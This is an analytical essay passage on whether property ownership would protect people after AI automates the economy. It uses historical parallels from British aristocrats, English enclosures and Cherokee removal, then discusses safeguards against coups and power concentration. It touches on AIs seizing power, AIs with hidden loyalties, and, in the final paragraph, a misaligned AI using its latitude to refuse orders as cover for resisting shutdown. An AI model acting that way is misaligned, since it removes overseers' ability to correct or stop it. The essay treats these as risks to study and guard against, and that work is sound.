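People who lost political power might still hope to live off their property. Hanson argues that they could, because machines would uphold the law in their own interest. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that ownership would not keep people in charge if AIs made all the decisions about people's property. He compares such owners to the landed aristocracies that industry left behind.

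The British aristocracy is one of the more comforting examples. In the mid-nineteenth century a few thousand families owned most of the land and dominated Parliament. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, which reduced farm rents. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, and death duties on the largest estates reached 40 per cent in 1919. Many families sold land, but over decades and at market prices, and plenty of their descendants are still rich.

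The example fits Millidge's claim that owners can lose control of an economy that other people run, and it suggests that they can do so without becoming poor. But the aristocrats had some advantages that people might not have in an economy run by machines. They could go into business or marry into industrial families, and the voters who taxed them had the same bodily needs. Even aristocrats could not count on a gentle decline, since Russian landowners lost everything within a few months of the October Revolution in 1917.

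The English enclosures are a closer parallel for people with little property. Between about 1750 and 1850, Parliament passed some 4,000 acts that turned open fields and commons, around a fifth of England, into private farms. Villagers who could prove a legal right to use the land usually received a plot in exchange, but often had to pay to fence it. Those who had grazed a cow or gathered firewood only by custom generally got nothing. Promoters needed the consent of the owners of most of the land, but not of most villagers, who also could not vote in parliamentary elections.

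In this case, formal ownership protected people fairly well, while customary use protected them badly. Most families who lost the commons could still sell their labour, because farms and factories needed workers. Herders without legal title could lose land that suits solar panels, as those families lost the commons, and people who live on a public payment could lose it if parliament changed the law. After full automation, neither group would have wages to fall back on.

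Native Americans lost land that they formally owned. For much of the eighteenth century, their nations were valuable to Europeans as suppliers of furs and as allies in the wars between Britain and France, so they could play one power off against another. After the War of 1812, the United States no longer had a serious rival in the east, and settlers wanted the land much more than trade with the people living on it.

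The Cherokee had treaties, a written constitution and prosperous farms. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and by common estimates some 4,000 died. Later losses involved less force. An 1887 law divided reservations into private plots and opened the "surplus" land to settlers, and many owners lost their plots through sales, unpaid taxes and fraud. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about two-thirds of the 138 million acres they had held in 1887.

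This comparison is the most worrying because the victims had property and had won in court, but no longer had anything the stronger side needed. It is imperfect because settlers and their politicians had never depended on Cherokee shareholders and saw the Cherokee as outsiders. People would start out owning the machines and the companies, and might have written the machines' instructions. The comparison would fit much better if AIs took power for themselves, or if a small group of people did and saw everyone else as in the way.

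### Safeguards

Drago and Laine propose three kinds of safeguard. They would develop defences against AI-related disasters, partly so that nobody could use the danger to justify concentrating control. They would spread AI widely, first as tools that make workers more productive and later as systems that act for individual users. They would also make governments more answerable to ordinary people before the incentives change.

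AI tools that help workers would keep people useful for longer, but only until the AI did better without human help, the stage Cotra calls supremacy. After that, an AI that worked on its owner's behalf could still earn money for that person. Like shares or land, it would protect its owner only as long as someone enforced the owner's claim to it.

Strengthening institutions early has the best historical support, because Norway and the other countries that handled oil well were already fairly democratic when they found it. A constitution could, for example, guarantee everyone a share in a national fund before the AI revenue arrived. Citizens could demand this more effectively while they could still strike, withhold taxes or refuse to enlist. But a country that shared its output generously could fall behind in an arms race, so such promises would be safer if rival states agreed to limit their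 automated forces and could check each other's compliance.

To guard against coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, that independent experts examine the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single person or small group have sole control of the most capable ones. An army of machines that obeyed the law would restore a check similar to the one human soldiers provide when they refuse orders to fire.

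However, such a machine would have to judge for itself whether an order was legal, and a misaligned AI could use the same freedom to disobey people trying to switch it off. Designers could reduce this risk by allowing a military AI to refuse an order but not to act on its own. The refusal would then need to reach a court or legislature quickly, and that body would need some force that the person who gave the order did not command.
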